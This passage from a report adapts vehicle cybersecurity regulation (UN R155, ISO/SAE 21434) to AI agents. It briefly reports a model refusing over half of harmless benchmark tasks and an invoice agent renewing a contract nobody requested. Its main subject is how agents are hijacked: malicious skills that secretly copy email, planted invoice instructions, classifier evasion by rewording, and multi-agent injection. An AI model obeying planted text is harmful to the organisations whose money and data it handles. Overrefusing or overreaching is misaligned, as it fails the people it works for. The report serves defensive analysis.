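*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 skills from two community registries. An automated scan flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran each one in an isolated environment baited with fake passwords and keys, then reviewed by hand the 762 that did something alarming. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. One actor was behind more than half of them. A skill called "email" sent the attacker a hidden copy of every message, and someone could plausibly have added it to the invoice agent. The registries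 removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

The true number was probably higher. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, and 93% of a sample of the unconfirmed candidates contained triggers that had not gone off in that time. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a far larger count from Cisco, which reported more than 800 malicious skills planted in another registry, ClawHub, roughly a fifth of its contents. It also describes a warning from CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cyber security service, about a fake "DeepSeek-Claw" skill that tricked developers and AI agents into running malicious installation steps.

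The difference may come partly from the registries and partly from the methods. Marketplaces now scan skills automatically, and *Context Matters* (2026) notes that a high share of warnings could mean either many malicious skills or many false alarms. Liu and colleagues could confirm fewer than 4% of the skills their own scan had flagged, which is a reason to be cautious about scanners.

The study's most important finding for R155's approach is that most of the malicious content was in plain-language instructions, which contained 84% of the 632 flaws catalogued. Executable code contained less than 9%. In a vehicle, a secure environment can keep an app's code away from the brakes. But the agent reads a skill's instructions in the same stream of text as its builder's, and it already has permission to pay invoices. Isolating the skill's scripts would not stop the agent from following an instruction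 to copy in an extra recipient and keep quiet about it. Containment therefore has to restrict what the agent itself can do once it has read the skill.

A different problem with MCP servers is that the tool in use today may not be the one that somebody checked. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 370 had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name. The protocol doesn't notify existing users when this happens. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The study also reports that about 41% of these servers changed something silently, which is less worrying than it sounds because the figure includes any server whose owner reworded its description.

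The registry does not keep versions of the tool definitions, which describe what each tool does to the model. This makes it hard to apply R155's idea of protecting software from alteration unless the builder keeps its own record of every approved tool and blocks any tool that no longer matches it.

Kraishan's scan of 14,353 servers found no openly malicious instructions in tool descriptions, though it could have missed disguised ones. The most common serious weakness was careless exposure to the network, for example with authentication switched off, which affected about 7% of the servers after correction for false alarms. Popularity was a poor guide to safety, so a builder can't rely on star counts to choose safe tools.

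### Modified vehicles and separately approved parts

The UN is working out what happens when another company adds equipment to an approved vehicle, for instance to turn a van into an ambulance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that GRVA adopted an amendment to R155 and accompanying guidance in September 2026, and that both go to WP.29 in March 2027. The guidance requires a new approval for a modified vehicle unless the company gives clear evidence that the original one remains valid. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the original approval would remain valid if the added equipment poses negligible risk and is fitted to the manufacturer's specifications. It would also remain valid for standard non-automotive equipment that connects only for power and adds no risk, such as a fridge in a camper van.

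A second set of drafts would let makers of electronic parts obtain their own R155 approvals. Under EU law, an authority can approve a component independently of any vehicle, but a separate technical unit only in relation to specified vehicle types. The UK's first concept, in April 2026, covered both. By August the UK had dropped separate technical units as a first step and limited the scheme to components that only draw power or read data through approved interfaces. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a review in June had concluded that parts that send data to the vehicle or control it need their own approval and a joint risk analysis by the vehicle's manufacturer and the installer.

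Responsibility remains unsettled. In November NTSEL, a Japanese vehicle testing laboratory, asked whether the part maker or the vehicle maker would need the management certificate for installation. The task force plans to submit a working document in January 2027. The proposal would also require the part maker to tell the vehicle maker when support for the part will end, but the consequences for the vehicle are still under discussion (GlobalAutoRegs, summary of answers to Japan's questions).

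Separating parts that only read data from parts that send it would put almost every agent tool in the stricter category. A car part that only reads data can't send the car instructions. An agent's tool is useful because it sends text to the model, and under MCP the tool's description enters the model's input before anyone has used the tool. Even a currency converter would be classed with the parts that send data to the vehicle. No builder could carry out a joint risk analysis with the owners of 21,643 servers. A builder could reduce the number of servers that need one by restricting what they can send, for example by writing the converter's description itself and accepting only a number back. A web search tool restricted in this way would no longer be useful.

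A learned model would also fit the category that the UK has set aside. How well it resists an attack depends on the instructions and tools around it, so its approval, like a separate technical unit's, could cover only its performance in specified kinds of agent. CLEPA, the parts suppliers' association, makes a related argument about cars in GlobalAutoRegs' *Component/STU type approval under UN R155*. It opposes separate approval of parts that a vehicle needs for its initial approval, because security depends on how the systems interact and the vehicle manufacturer can see the whole architecture. An agent builder can see how the parts connect but usually not how the developer trained the model. If the authority approved only the finished agent, it would depend on what the developer chose to disclose, while approving only the model would leave out the permissions that make a hijacking damaging.

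Under the rule for modified vehicles, a deployer that added an email skill to the invoice agent would need a new approval, or clear evidence that the old one was still valid. Few finance departments could produce such evidence. The builder is better placed to test add-ons with the agent once for all its customers, publish a list of those it has tested, and block the rest.

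## Analysing threats and rating risks

Once a manufacturer has defined a vehicle type, it has to work out how someone might attack that type and which attacks to address first. R155 (Official Journal of the European Union) requires an "exhaustive" risk assessment that covers the type's individual elements and their interactions with one another and with outside systems. It does not prescribe a method, but the usual one is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), part of the vehicle security standard ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO, 2021).

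### The steps of a TARA

Analysts start from an "item", a component or group of components that performs a function of the vehicle, such as updating its software. They then take seven steps, which *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) sets out in order:

1. List the assets, meaning things whose compromise would cause harm, and the damage scenarios that could follow.
2. Describe the threat scenarios, the ways in which someone could compromise each asset.
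3. Rate the impact of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe, considering safety, money, the vehicle's operation and privacy.
4. Find the attack paths, the sequences of actions that would carry out each threat scenario.
5. Rate the feasibility of each attack path as very low, low, medium or high.
6. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. Decide how to treat the risk: avoid it by removing its source, reduce it, share it (through insurance, for example) or accept it.

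The standard's example matrix for the sixth step is as follows.

| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, the easiest path normally determines the scenario's rating. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, warn that an analyst who starts with laboratory attacks on a valuable key may overlook an open debug port through which anyone can read it. Until the manufacturer closes the port, making the laboratory attack harder does not lower the risk value.

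When the manufacturer decides to reduce a risk, the analysts write a cybersecurity goal, such as "nobody can install unauthorised firmware". Medam and Quinelato (2026) point out in *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* that the standard does not require anyone to trace the goal to a particular rule on a particular device.

### Scoring the attacker's effort

ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods for rating attack feasibility. The most detailed one adds up points for what an attacker would need, so a higher total means a harder attack. *Risk Assessment Graphs* reproduces the same example values as Breier and Hou.

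| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 1 month: 4; 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

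| Total points | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|
| 0–13 | High |
| 14–19 | Medium |
| 20–24 | Low |
| 25 or more | Very low |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. The steps between levels are uneven. An attack that takes two months scores 13 points more for time than one that takes a month, which can move its rating from High to Medium or from Medium to Very low.

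### Tampering with a car's firmware

Suppose the item is the update function of a brake control unit. The asset is the integrity of the unit's firmware, the damage scenario is a car that fails to brake, and the impact is severe. In the threat scenario, someone installs altered firmware on another person's car.

In one hardware attack path, the attacker removes the control unit and aims an electromagnetic pulse at its processor while it checks an update. The pulse makes the processor skip the check and accept the altered firmware, and the attacker refits the unit. Breier and Hou derived scores for this kind of attack from published cases. The first person to do it needs up to six months (17), an expert's skill (6), public knowledge (0) and specialised equipment (4). Removing and refitting a stranger's control unit unnoticed is difficult (10), so the total is 37 and the feasibility is Very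 low. With a severe impact, the risk value is 2.

Once someone has published the method, a follower needs only about a week to carry it out. This lowers the time score from 17 to 1 and the total to 21, which raises the feasibility rating to Low and the risk value to 3. An owner who does it to their own car has unlimited access, which lowers the total to 11 and raises the feasibility rating to High. That case matters when the change endangers other people, as a disabled speed limiter might. Breier and Hou note that this one step can receive any of the four ratings depending on who the attacker is and whether someone has already published the method, neither of which relates to the unit's design. They recommend rating the step for a follower unless there is evidence that each attacker would have to repeat the research.

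Attackers may have an easier path that doesn't require a pulse generator. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, describe a real car whose communications unit contained hard-coded certificates and private keys. Testers could use these to intercept and alter an update between the manufacturer's servers and the car. The receiving unit checked the package but installed it even when the check failed. The researchers rated the attack's feasibility as Medium and gave it the highest impact rating, which resulted in a risk value of 4.

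### An email that makes the invoice agent pay

For the invoice agent, the asset is the integrity of the company's payments, and the damage scenario is money sent to a criminal. The standard's ratings cover harm to road users, but an organisation can add categories for its own assets. The company therefore has to set a financial scale. Suppose it counts a loss of €5,000 as moderate and a loss of €150,000 as major.

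The attack is the false invoice described earlier, with a hidden line about a change of bank. Here the attacker also imitates a real supplier's style and claims that the finance team has already matched the invoice to an order.

| Factor | Firmware: follower, stranger's car | Injected email |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (about a week) | 1 (a few days of trying different wordings) |
| Specialist expertise | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) |
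| Knowledge of the item | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 10 (difficult) | 0 (unlimited: the mailbox is always open) |
| Equipment | 4 (specialised) | 0 (a laptop) |
| Total and feasibility | 21, Low | 4, High |

The risk value is 3 for one false payment and 4 for thirty. The rating hardly depends on the exact scores. If the attack took an expert a month, the total would be 10, which is still High. Most of the points in the table are for obstacles such as reaching the car, buying laboratory equipment and obtaining design documents, which an attacker who only has to send an email does not face.

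The standard's two other example methods give the same result. One rates any attack that can be carried out over a network as High. The other uses a formula from CVSS, a common scoring system for software flaws. The email gets the highest possible exploitability score, 3.89, because the attack is simple to carry out and needs neither an account nor any action by an employee. Both methods rate every attack that needs physical access as Very low, no matter what protections are in place.

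However, unanimous ratings do little to help set priorities. Instructions planted in a web page or a tool's description would also score only a few points and so rate High for feasibility, which means the risk values would differ only by impact. The points also leave out how often an attack works. If 1% of injected emails succeed, an attacker needs about 100 attempts per payment, and if 0.01% succeed, about 10,000. Software can send either number within a day, so feasibility could be High in both cases. At the 20 attacks a month assumed earlier, the company would lose about 2.4 payments a year at the higher success rate and about one every 42 years at the lower. An assessment of an agent should therefore give the expected number of successful attacks alongside the risk value.

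The company could avoid the risk by removing the payment tool, reduce it by having a person confirm new bank details, insure against it, or accept it in writing.

### Equal risk values, different alarm rates

The feasibility rating of an attack on a car can also change when somebody finds an easier method. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) of Ohio State University simulated an attack on a lane-keeping system, which steers according to a sensor's reading of the car's position in its lane. The attacker alters only that reading, between the sensor and the control unit. A sudden jump would set off alarms, so the attacker first records normal traffic on the car's network and fits a statistical model that predicts the next reading. During the attack, the attacker sends the control unit the predicted reading plus an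 error. The error grows gradually enough that the system accepts it and steers to correct a deviation that does not exist.

The simulated car ended up 1.25 metres off its intended line. A deviation of 0.9 metres was enough to leave the lane, and the car was outside it for 9.21 of the attack's 9.6 seconds. Each of the seven attack monitors was tuned to raise an alarm on 1% of normal readings, and none raised an alarm on more than 2.4% of readings during the attack.

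Earlier stealthy attacks of this kind relied on confidential design data, such as the equations that describe the car's motion and the settings of its filter. The researchers gave a second simulated attacker that data, and it did no better than the first, which lacked it. Yet the two attackers have very different scores under the attack-potential table.

| Factor | With design data | With recorded traffic only |
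|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 |
| Specialist expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total and feasibility | 21, Low | 8, High |

The 13-point fall raised the feasibility rating from Low to High. For a severe impact, this raised the risk value from 3 to 5. A manufacturer that had relied on the secrecy of its design data would have underestimated the risk.

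The researchers then compared the stealthy attack with four crude ones: withholding the reading, freezing it, replaying an old recording and sending random values. All five combine severe impact with High feasibility, so all five have a risk value of 5. But the best monitor for each crude attack raised an alarm on between 66% of readings (freezing) and 100% (withholding), against less than 2.4% for the stealthy one. To separate them, ud din and Ahmed propose a detection-conditioned risk value:

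R = 1 + I × F × E, where E = 1 − the highest alarm rate of any monitor.

The risk value is 1 + I × F × E, where I and F are numbers for impact and feasibility, and E is the share of the attack that the best monitor misses. The standard already offers the same formula without E. For an attack with the top risk value, I × F is 4. The attack that freezes the reading therefore scores 1 + 4 × 0.338 = 2.35, while the stealthy attack stays at about 4.9.

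The proposal corrects an omission, but an alarm rate per reading poorly predicts whether anyone will stop the attack. The simulation produced 1,000 readings a second, so a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about ten false alarms every second during normal driving. A real system would need a rule for how many alarms justify a response. Under almost any such rule, an attack that triggers an alarm on 66% of readings would stand out within moments, yet the formula still gives it more than the minimum score. The formula also leaves out timing. If the invoice agent pays a false invoice in seconds, an alarm the next morning may come too late to recover the money.

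Detection also depends on how hard the attacker tries to avoid it. If a filter catches 90% of known injected emails, the formula would cut a risk value of 4 to 1.3. But if an attacker rewords the email until the filter misses it, the alarm rate for that attacker is near zero and the risk value is still 4. Analysts who use the formula should therefore use the alarm rate for attacks designed to evade the monitor.

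The study simulated one small car at about 20 km/h, with an attacker who could already rewrite messages on its network. The scores give little information about how easily an attacker could gain that access in a production car.

### Three lists of threats

Analysts find threat scenarios using catalogues and their own experience. Part A of R155's Annex 5 is a compulsory catalogue of 30 threats under seven headings. Examples range from staff who abuse their access to servers to a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. Parts B and C list the matching protections. The manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", so it can't ignore a threat just because the catalogue omits it.

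Three entries in the annex come close to covering the injected invoice. The first is accepting information from an untrusted source. The listed protection is to verify that messages are authentic and unaltered, but an email would pass both checks if the attacker had broken into the supplier's real mailbox. The second is messages with malicious content, but the examples are all messages between machines, such as diagnostic messages. The third is an innocent victim, such as an owner or a maintenance engineer, being tricked into enabling an attack. The invoice agent is in much the same position, but the annex has no entry for software being tricked, poisoned training data or false notes in an agent's memory.

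OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of weaknesses in web applications, published a list of agentic threats and followed it in December 2025 with a shorter top ten for agentic applications, which puts the hijacking of an agent's goals first. R155's annex already refers to OWASP for examples of security controls. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies.

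| Catalogue | Arranged by | What it offers for the false invoice | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| R155, Annex 5 Part A | Part of the vehicle or its surroundings | Untrusted sources, malicious messages, tricked people | Instructions hidden in ordinary text; learned models; agent memory |
| OWASP, agentic applications | Type of risk | Goal hijacking, misuse of tools, poisoned memory | Physical and real-time limits; how much harm a given agent could do |
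| MITRE ATLAS | Stage of an attack | Prompt injection, and how attackers prepare it | Impact on a particular company; harm without an attacker |

Someone assessing the invoice agent could draw threat scenarios from OWASP and attack paths from ATLAS, but would still need Annex 5 for ordinary server break-ins and stolen keys. None of these three catalogues replaces the company's own list of what it could lose. Even in the car industry, 15 practitioners judged the available catalogues inadequate in interviews cited by Medam and Quinelato.

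Cars that contain AI agents need both kinds of catalogue. In *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, Eslami and Yu (2025) consider a car with one agent that interprets what the user wants and another that proposes driving manoeuvres. They argue that OWASP's list of agentic risks leaves out the interaction between an agent and the car's sensors, networks and controls. For instance, an altered road sign like the one that fooled the Tesla can mislead the driving agent through the camera. A false memory about the user's preferences can also pass from one agent to the other as a genuine goal.

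In their design, a fixed set of rules checks every proposed manoeuvre, so no single agent interprets the user's wishes, plans the driving and approves the result. The invoice agent uses one model to read the invoice, decide what to do and check whether the invoice matches an order, so one injected line can corrupt every step.

Eslami and Yu also write that ISO/SAE 21434 and the UN rules assume deterministic components with well-defined behaviour. Some TARA steps rely on this assumption more than others. Analysts can list the invoice agent's assets and estimate losses without predicting the model's replies. Attack paths are harder to analyse, because the crucial step, in which the model follows the attacker's instructions, happens only some of the time and depends on the wording.

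### Whether an assessment can be exhaustive

An authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not carried out an exhaustive assessment, including if it skipped any threat in Annex 5. An authority can check the assessment against Annex 5, but it has no comparable way to confirm that the manufacturer has found every other relevant risk.

Experienced analysts miss attacks even on cars. Yang and colleagues built DefenseWeaver, a tool that uses language models to draw attack trees, which are diagrams of the ways an attacker could reach a goal. They compared its trees with those of human experts for six systems. The experts often overlooked unconventional attacks. They also treated two cars' door-control units too much alike and missed a debug connection that only one of the cars had. Reviewers gave the tool's trees 2.73 out of 4 for novelty and the experts' trees 1.33. These scores are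 weaker evidence than the missed connection, because the tool's developers ran the comparison and the reviewers included experts who had drawn competing trees. The developers also report that tests on real cars confirmed eleven attack paths, although in two of them read protection blocked the testers after they reached a debug port.

Nobody can list every possible attack on an agent. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 sequences of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but there are too many to check for the ones that would make the agent pay a false invoice.

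Listing every route and consequence is more realistic. Text can reach the invoice agent's model through emails, web pages, accounting records, its own notes and tool descriptions. A hijacked agent could pay money, change a supplier's details, send out confidential data, delete records or save a false note. Five routes and five harmful actions make 25 threat scenarios, and analysts can assess each one assuming that the model obeys the attacker. Adding a second harmful action to each scenario makes 125 and covers attacks that save a false note first and misdirect a payment later. The analysts could still overlook a route, or harm that arises from many small actions, but a reviewer can check the list against the agent's tools and permissions.

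The grid has to change whenever the agent does, because a new tool may add both a route and an action. *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (Czekster, 2025) says that a threat model may be obsolete by the time someone finishes updating it, and recommends generating threat models while the system runs. A builder could do part of this by generating the grid automatically from the agent's current configuration.

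### Secrecy and practice copies

Under the attack-potential table, secrecy can add up to 11 points. If the builder claims that the invoice agent's instructions and filters are strictly confidential and that an attacker needs to know them, the injected email's total rises from 4 to 15. Its feasibility then falls from High to Medium, and the risk value for thirty false payments drops from 4 to 3, even though the agent has not changed.

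Breier and Hou would reject that claim unless evidence supported it. They rate knowledge as public unless the manufacturer can show that the attacker needs controlled information and could not recover it from another unit of the same type. A car thief can buy a spare control unit and study it for months. Similarly, an attacker can become a customer, send invoices to their own copy of the invoice agent all day without the victim seeing, and keep the wordings that work.

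The attacker may not even need the same model. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere used freely available language models to find strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests. Some strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose inner workings the researchers couldn't see, though much less often on some chatbots than on others. The results show that attacks can transfer between models, but the success rates are a poor guide to current agents because the models are now old and the attacks came from the user rather than from a planted email. Developers often train models on similar text and by similar methods, so when looking for weaknesses in one model, it is sensible to start with those found in another.

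An attack developed on one model may not work on another, and two models can differ greatly in how well they resist the same email, so keeping a model private may still slow an attacker down. A builder that wants points for keeping its model private should show how much worse attacks perform when the attacker has practised only on other models. The company can make passwords and payment keys unique to each customer and replace them after a leak, but it cannot remove a model's weaknesses so easily.

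### One attack on many copies

The example matrix combines impact and feasibility but has no entry for how many vehicles one attack could affect. This makes little difference for an attack like pulling a control unit out of a car, which harms only that car and must be repeated for the next. It matters more for the Jeep attack, because many cars had the same exposed service.

Breier and Hou address this by asking whether an attack affects more than the unit attacked, for instance because many cars share a key. If it does and the impact is major or severe, the manufacturer must show by testing that the protection resists the attack. Until the results exist, the analysts rate the risk as if the protection offered no resistance. Every copy of the invoice agent contains the same model, so until the builder had test results, this rule would require it to rate the agent as if the model obeyed the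 attacker.

Suppose 1,000 companies use the agent and an attacker sends each of them one email with a 1% chance of success. If the copies fail independently, about ten companies pay, and the total loss is about €50,000. But if the same wordings tend to fool every copy, the attacker can practise on one until an email works, then send it to all 1,000 companies. The loss could reach €5 million. The real figure would probably lie in between, because the model's output is partly random and each company's copy reads different records and notes. If the email worked on half of the copies, the loss would be €2.5 million.

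Shared weaknesses also reduce the value of having a second copy of the model check the first one's payments. If each copy independently misses 1% of attacks, the pair misses only 0.01%, but if the same wording gets past both, the pair misses close to 1%.

Each deployer sees only its own agent, and may reasonably rate a single false payment as moderate and accept the risk. Only the builder and the model developer can see that 1,000 companies have accepted the same risk, so they need their own damage scenario in which every copy of the agent fails in the same week.

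## Choosing protections against hijacking

After rating the risks, a manufacturer has to choose protections, which R155 calls mitigations. Annex 5 of the regulation (Official Journal of the European Union) links each threat in its Part A to one or more mitigations. Part B lists mitigations for the vehicle, and Part C lists those for things outside it, such as the servers it connects to.

The manufacturer must implement every listed mitigation that is relevant to a risk it has identified. If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer must implement another appropriate one.

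Some entries are stricter than others. A vehicle "shall verify" the messages it receives, but measures to detect malicious messages on its internal network only "should be considered", and several entries require only best practice. Four of the stricter entries have fairly clear equivalents for the invoice agent.

| Mitigation | Example of a listed threat | What R155 requires | Equivalent for the invoice agent |
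|---|---|---|---|
| M10 | Accepting information from an untrusted source | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered | Check that an email really came from the supplier |
| M7 | Unauthorised changes to data or code | Access control | Restrict who can change orders, bank details and the agent's instructions |
| M18 | A person tricked into enabling an attack | Roles and privileges based on least privilege | Give the agent only the permissions it needs to pay ordinary invoices |
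| M21 | Corrupted or badly secured third-party software | Assess and authenticate software, and protect it from alteration | Test each tool and block any that has changed |

### Authentic messages with hostile content

Verifying messages works well inside a car, where the format allows only a few commands, but an authentic email can contain any text. It may come from a supplier's hacked mailbox, or include a subcontractor's PDF that the supplier forwarded without noticing a line of white text. Verification establishes who sent the text, but the agent also needs to know which parts of it to act on. It can't ignore every outside instruction, because a supplier may legitimately ask it to quote a reference number.

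The check is still worth having because it stops the easiest attack, in which a stranger imitates a supplier from another address. But under R155's rule on substitutes, M10 would count as insufficient for this risk, so the builder would have to add another protection.

### Least privilege for an agent that attackers can trick

The invoice agent's position resembles that of a person who has been tricked. Parts B and C both call for least privilege (M18) against this threat. The measure carries over well because it limits what the victim can do after the trick has worked, whether the victim is a clerk or a learned model.

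The invoice agent can edit supplier records and make any number of payments, but it needs neither power to pay an ordinary invoice. The payment system could refuse to pay an account that is not on file, to pay more than an order's total, or to send a total of more than €5,000 to an account added in the last 30 days.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends placing such controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. In its example, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody has asked it to enter into a contract. A spending limit would not catch this, but a rule requiring an existing order for every payment would.

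Access control (M7) has to support that rule. A hijacked agent uses its own valid login, so access control helps only if that login lacks the dangerous permission. If the agent could create orders, an attacker could have it create one and then pay the matching invoice, so someone else must control orders and bank details. For manipulated sensor data, the annex also suggests comparing several sources. A finance department can do the equivalent by phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

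Software assessment (M21) applies to the agent's tools and skills, which can change after approval. OpenAI advises blocking any actions that an update adds until someone has reviewed them. M21 does little about the false invoice because an email would count as a message under the annex, even though its text can direct the agent much as a program would.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Model developers try to make the model itself resist planted instructions by teaching it an instruction hierarchy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes a version in which the system's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's and then tool output. The developer trains the model on examples in which these sources conflict and rewards it for following the higher-ranked one. The invoice agent's standing instructions, for instance, would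 outrank an emailed request to pay a different account. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the method to a 2024 experiment that used three levels and artificial conflicts.

This ranking is a learned tendency, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out that a model can still give too much weight to lower-priority text. But the tendency has become much stronger. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, each on 949 attack cases in simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. With no other defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against the older GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark and does not show that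 the model is immune.

The Decoder reports similar progress, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios that tested the model as a browser agent. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

If those attempts were independent, 2.0% after 15 would mean about 0.13% per attempt. At 20 attacks a month, the invoice agent would then make one false payment roughly every three years, compared with 2.4 a year at the 1% rate assumed earlier. An attacker who practises on a private copy of the agent could do better, and repeated attempts helped attackers a great deal against earlier models. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 was tested operating a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt,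 the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

Ranking needs no extra model calls once the developer has trained the model, but it can make the model refuse harmless work. In the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 tasks that contained no attack. They suspect that it associated the well-known benchmark with attacks. If so, the company would see fewer refusals with real invoices, but it should measure them before relying on the agent.

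A larger model is not necessarily safer. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 freely downloadable models, most of them small. In two model families, the larger models followed planted instructions more often, which is another reason to require separate test results for each model.

### Screening inputs with classifiers

A classifier is a second, usually small, model that checks incoming text for planted instructions before the agent reads it. It may remove the suspicious passage or withhold the whole document. Builders can add a classifier to any agent without retraining the main model.

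Classifiers work well against attacks similar to those in their training data. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several classifiers against the benchmark's standard attack and against versions that another language model rewrote over six rounds, using only feedback on which attempts had succeeded. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, a classifier called PIGuard stopped every standard attack but let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones. Another, ProtectAI, let through 7.2% of the standard attacks and 15.4% of the rewritten ones.

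These two classifiers also cut the agent's completion of harmless tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed text that the agent needed. The loss was greater in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), whose 60 tasks all include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a request to log in before paying. An agent using GPT-4o completed 53% of these tasks without a defence, 10% with PIGuard and none with ProtectAI.

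A false invoice may not need to contain an instruction. If it lists the attacker's account under "payment details", it looks like any other invoice, and a classifier that searches for commands won't find any. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often when the user leaves more to outside content. With no defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases where the user had specified everything, 63.9% where the user named the action but left details such as the payee or amount to a document, and 87.5% where the document also determined the action. The invoice agent is in the middle group whenever it pays an invoice.

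### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Programmers once faced a similar problem with databases, where an attacker could type a command into a web form and have the database run it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, note that the solution was to fix the structure of the command before adding the user's data, rather than to improve detection. Ordinary language has no such fixed structure, so agent designers have tried to separate commands from data outside the model.

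CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does this with two models and an interpreter, a program that runs code. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the untrusted data, and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. The interpreter runs the program, labels every value with its source and who may see it, and checks security policies before each tool call.

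For the invoice agent, the program might look like this:

```
email   = read_message(message_id)
invoice = extract(email, "order number, amount, account")
order   = find_order(invoice.order_number)
record  = find_supplier(order.supplier)
if invoice.amount == order.amount and invoice.account == record.account:
    pay(record.account, order.amount)
else:
    send_to_employee(invoice)
```

Suppose that the email contains the hidden line about a change of bank.

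1. The planning model writes the program without seeing the email, so the hidden line cannot affect it.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model extracts the three fields. The hidden line may fool it into returning the attacker's account number, and the interpreter labels all three values as coming from the email.
4. The program looks up the order and the supplier's record, and finds that the two account numbers differ.
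5. It sends the invoice to an employee. The instruction to update the supplier's record has no effect because the program contains no such step.

The planning model might have written a worse program that paid whatever account was listed on the invoice. The attacker could then have redirected the money without changing the program. The policies exist to prevent this. A policy could require the payee's account number to come from the supplier's record, and the interpreter would refuse the payment because the number's label showed that it came from an email.

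Labels are only as reliable as the records behind them. If a planted email led the agent to save a false account number in January, the interpreter would treat that number as trusted in February. Narisetty and colleagues identify the initial assignment of trust as a weak point in all designs of this kind. This weakness is another reason to remove the invoice agent's permission to edit bank details.

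The attacker can also still influence which of the program's existing branches runs. For example, an email that quotes the number, amount and account of another supplier's open order might cause the company to pay that supplier early. This is a nuisance, but the money goes to a genuine supplier, not the attacker.

### When one agent passes text to another

Splitting work between several agents can undo CaMeL's protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked a database agent to fetch job applicants' details and a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. Each agent used CaMeL. An instruction planted in the database had no effect on the coordinator or the database agent, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated that request as coming from its user, so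 the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The proposed remedy gives each request two parts, a trusted instruction and a set of sealed values that the receiving agent's planning model cannot read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains text derived from a tool. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with the two-part requests. These tests used no policies on data, so they measured only whether attackers could change the agents' steps. An attacker who swapped an account number might have succeeded more often.

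### What the separation costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, in its original evaluation, completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text by which developers charge). No attack within its stated scope succeeded.

CaMeL has done less well in later tests. In AgentDyn, it completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models for which Li and colleagues give full results. Every task required the agent to change its plan after seeing new information, which a program written in advance cannot do. With the small models that Xu and colleagues tested, CaMeL stopped all but 20 of 13,935 attacks, and completed only 24.9% of harmless tasks, compared with 59.4% without a defence. Many of the programs those models wrote would not run.

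CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. On a separate set of 112 multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

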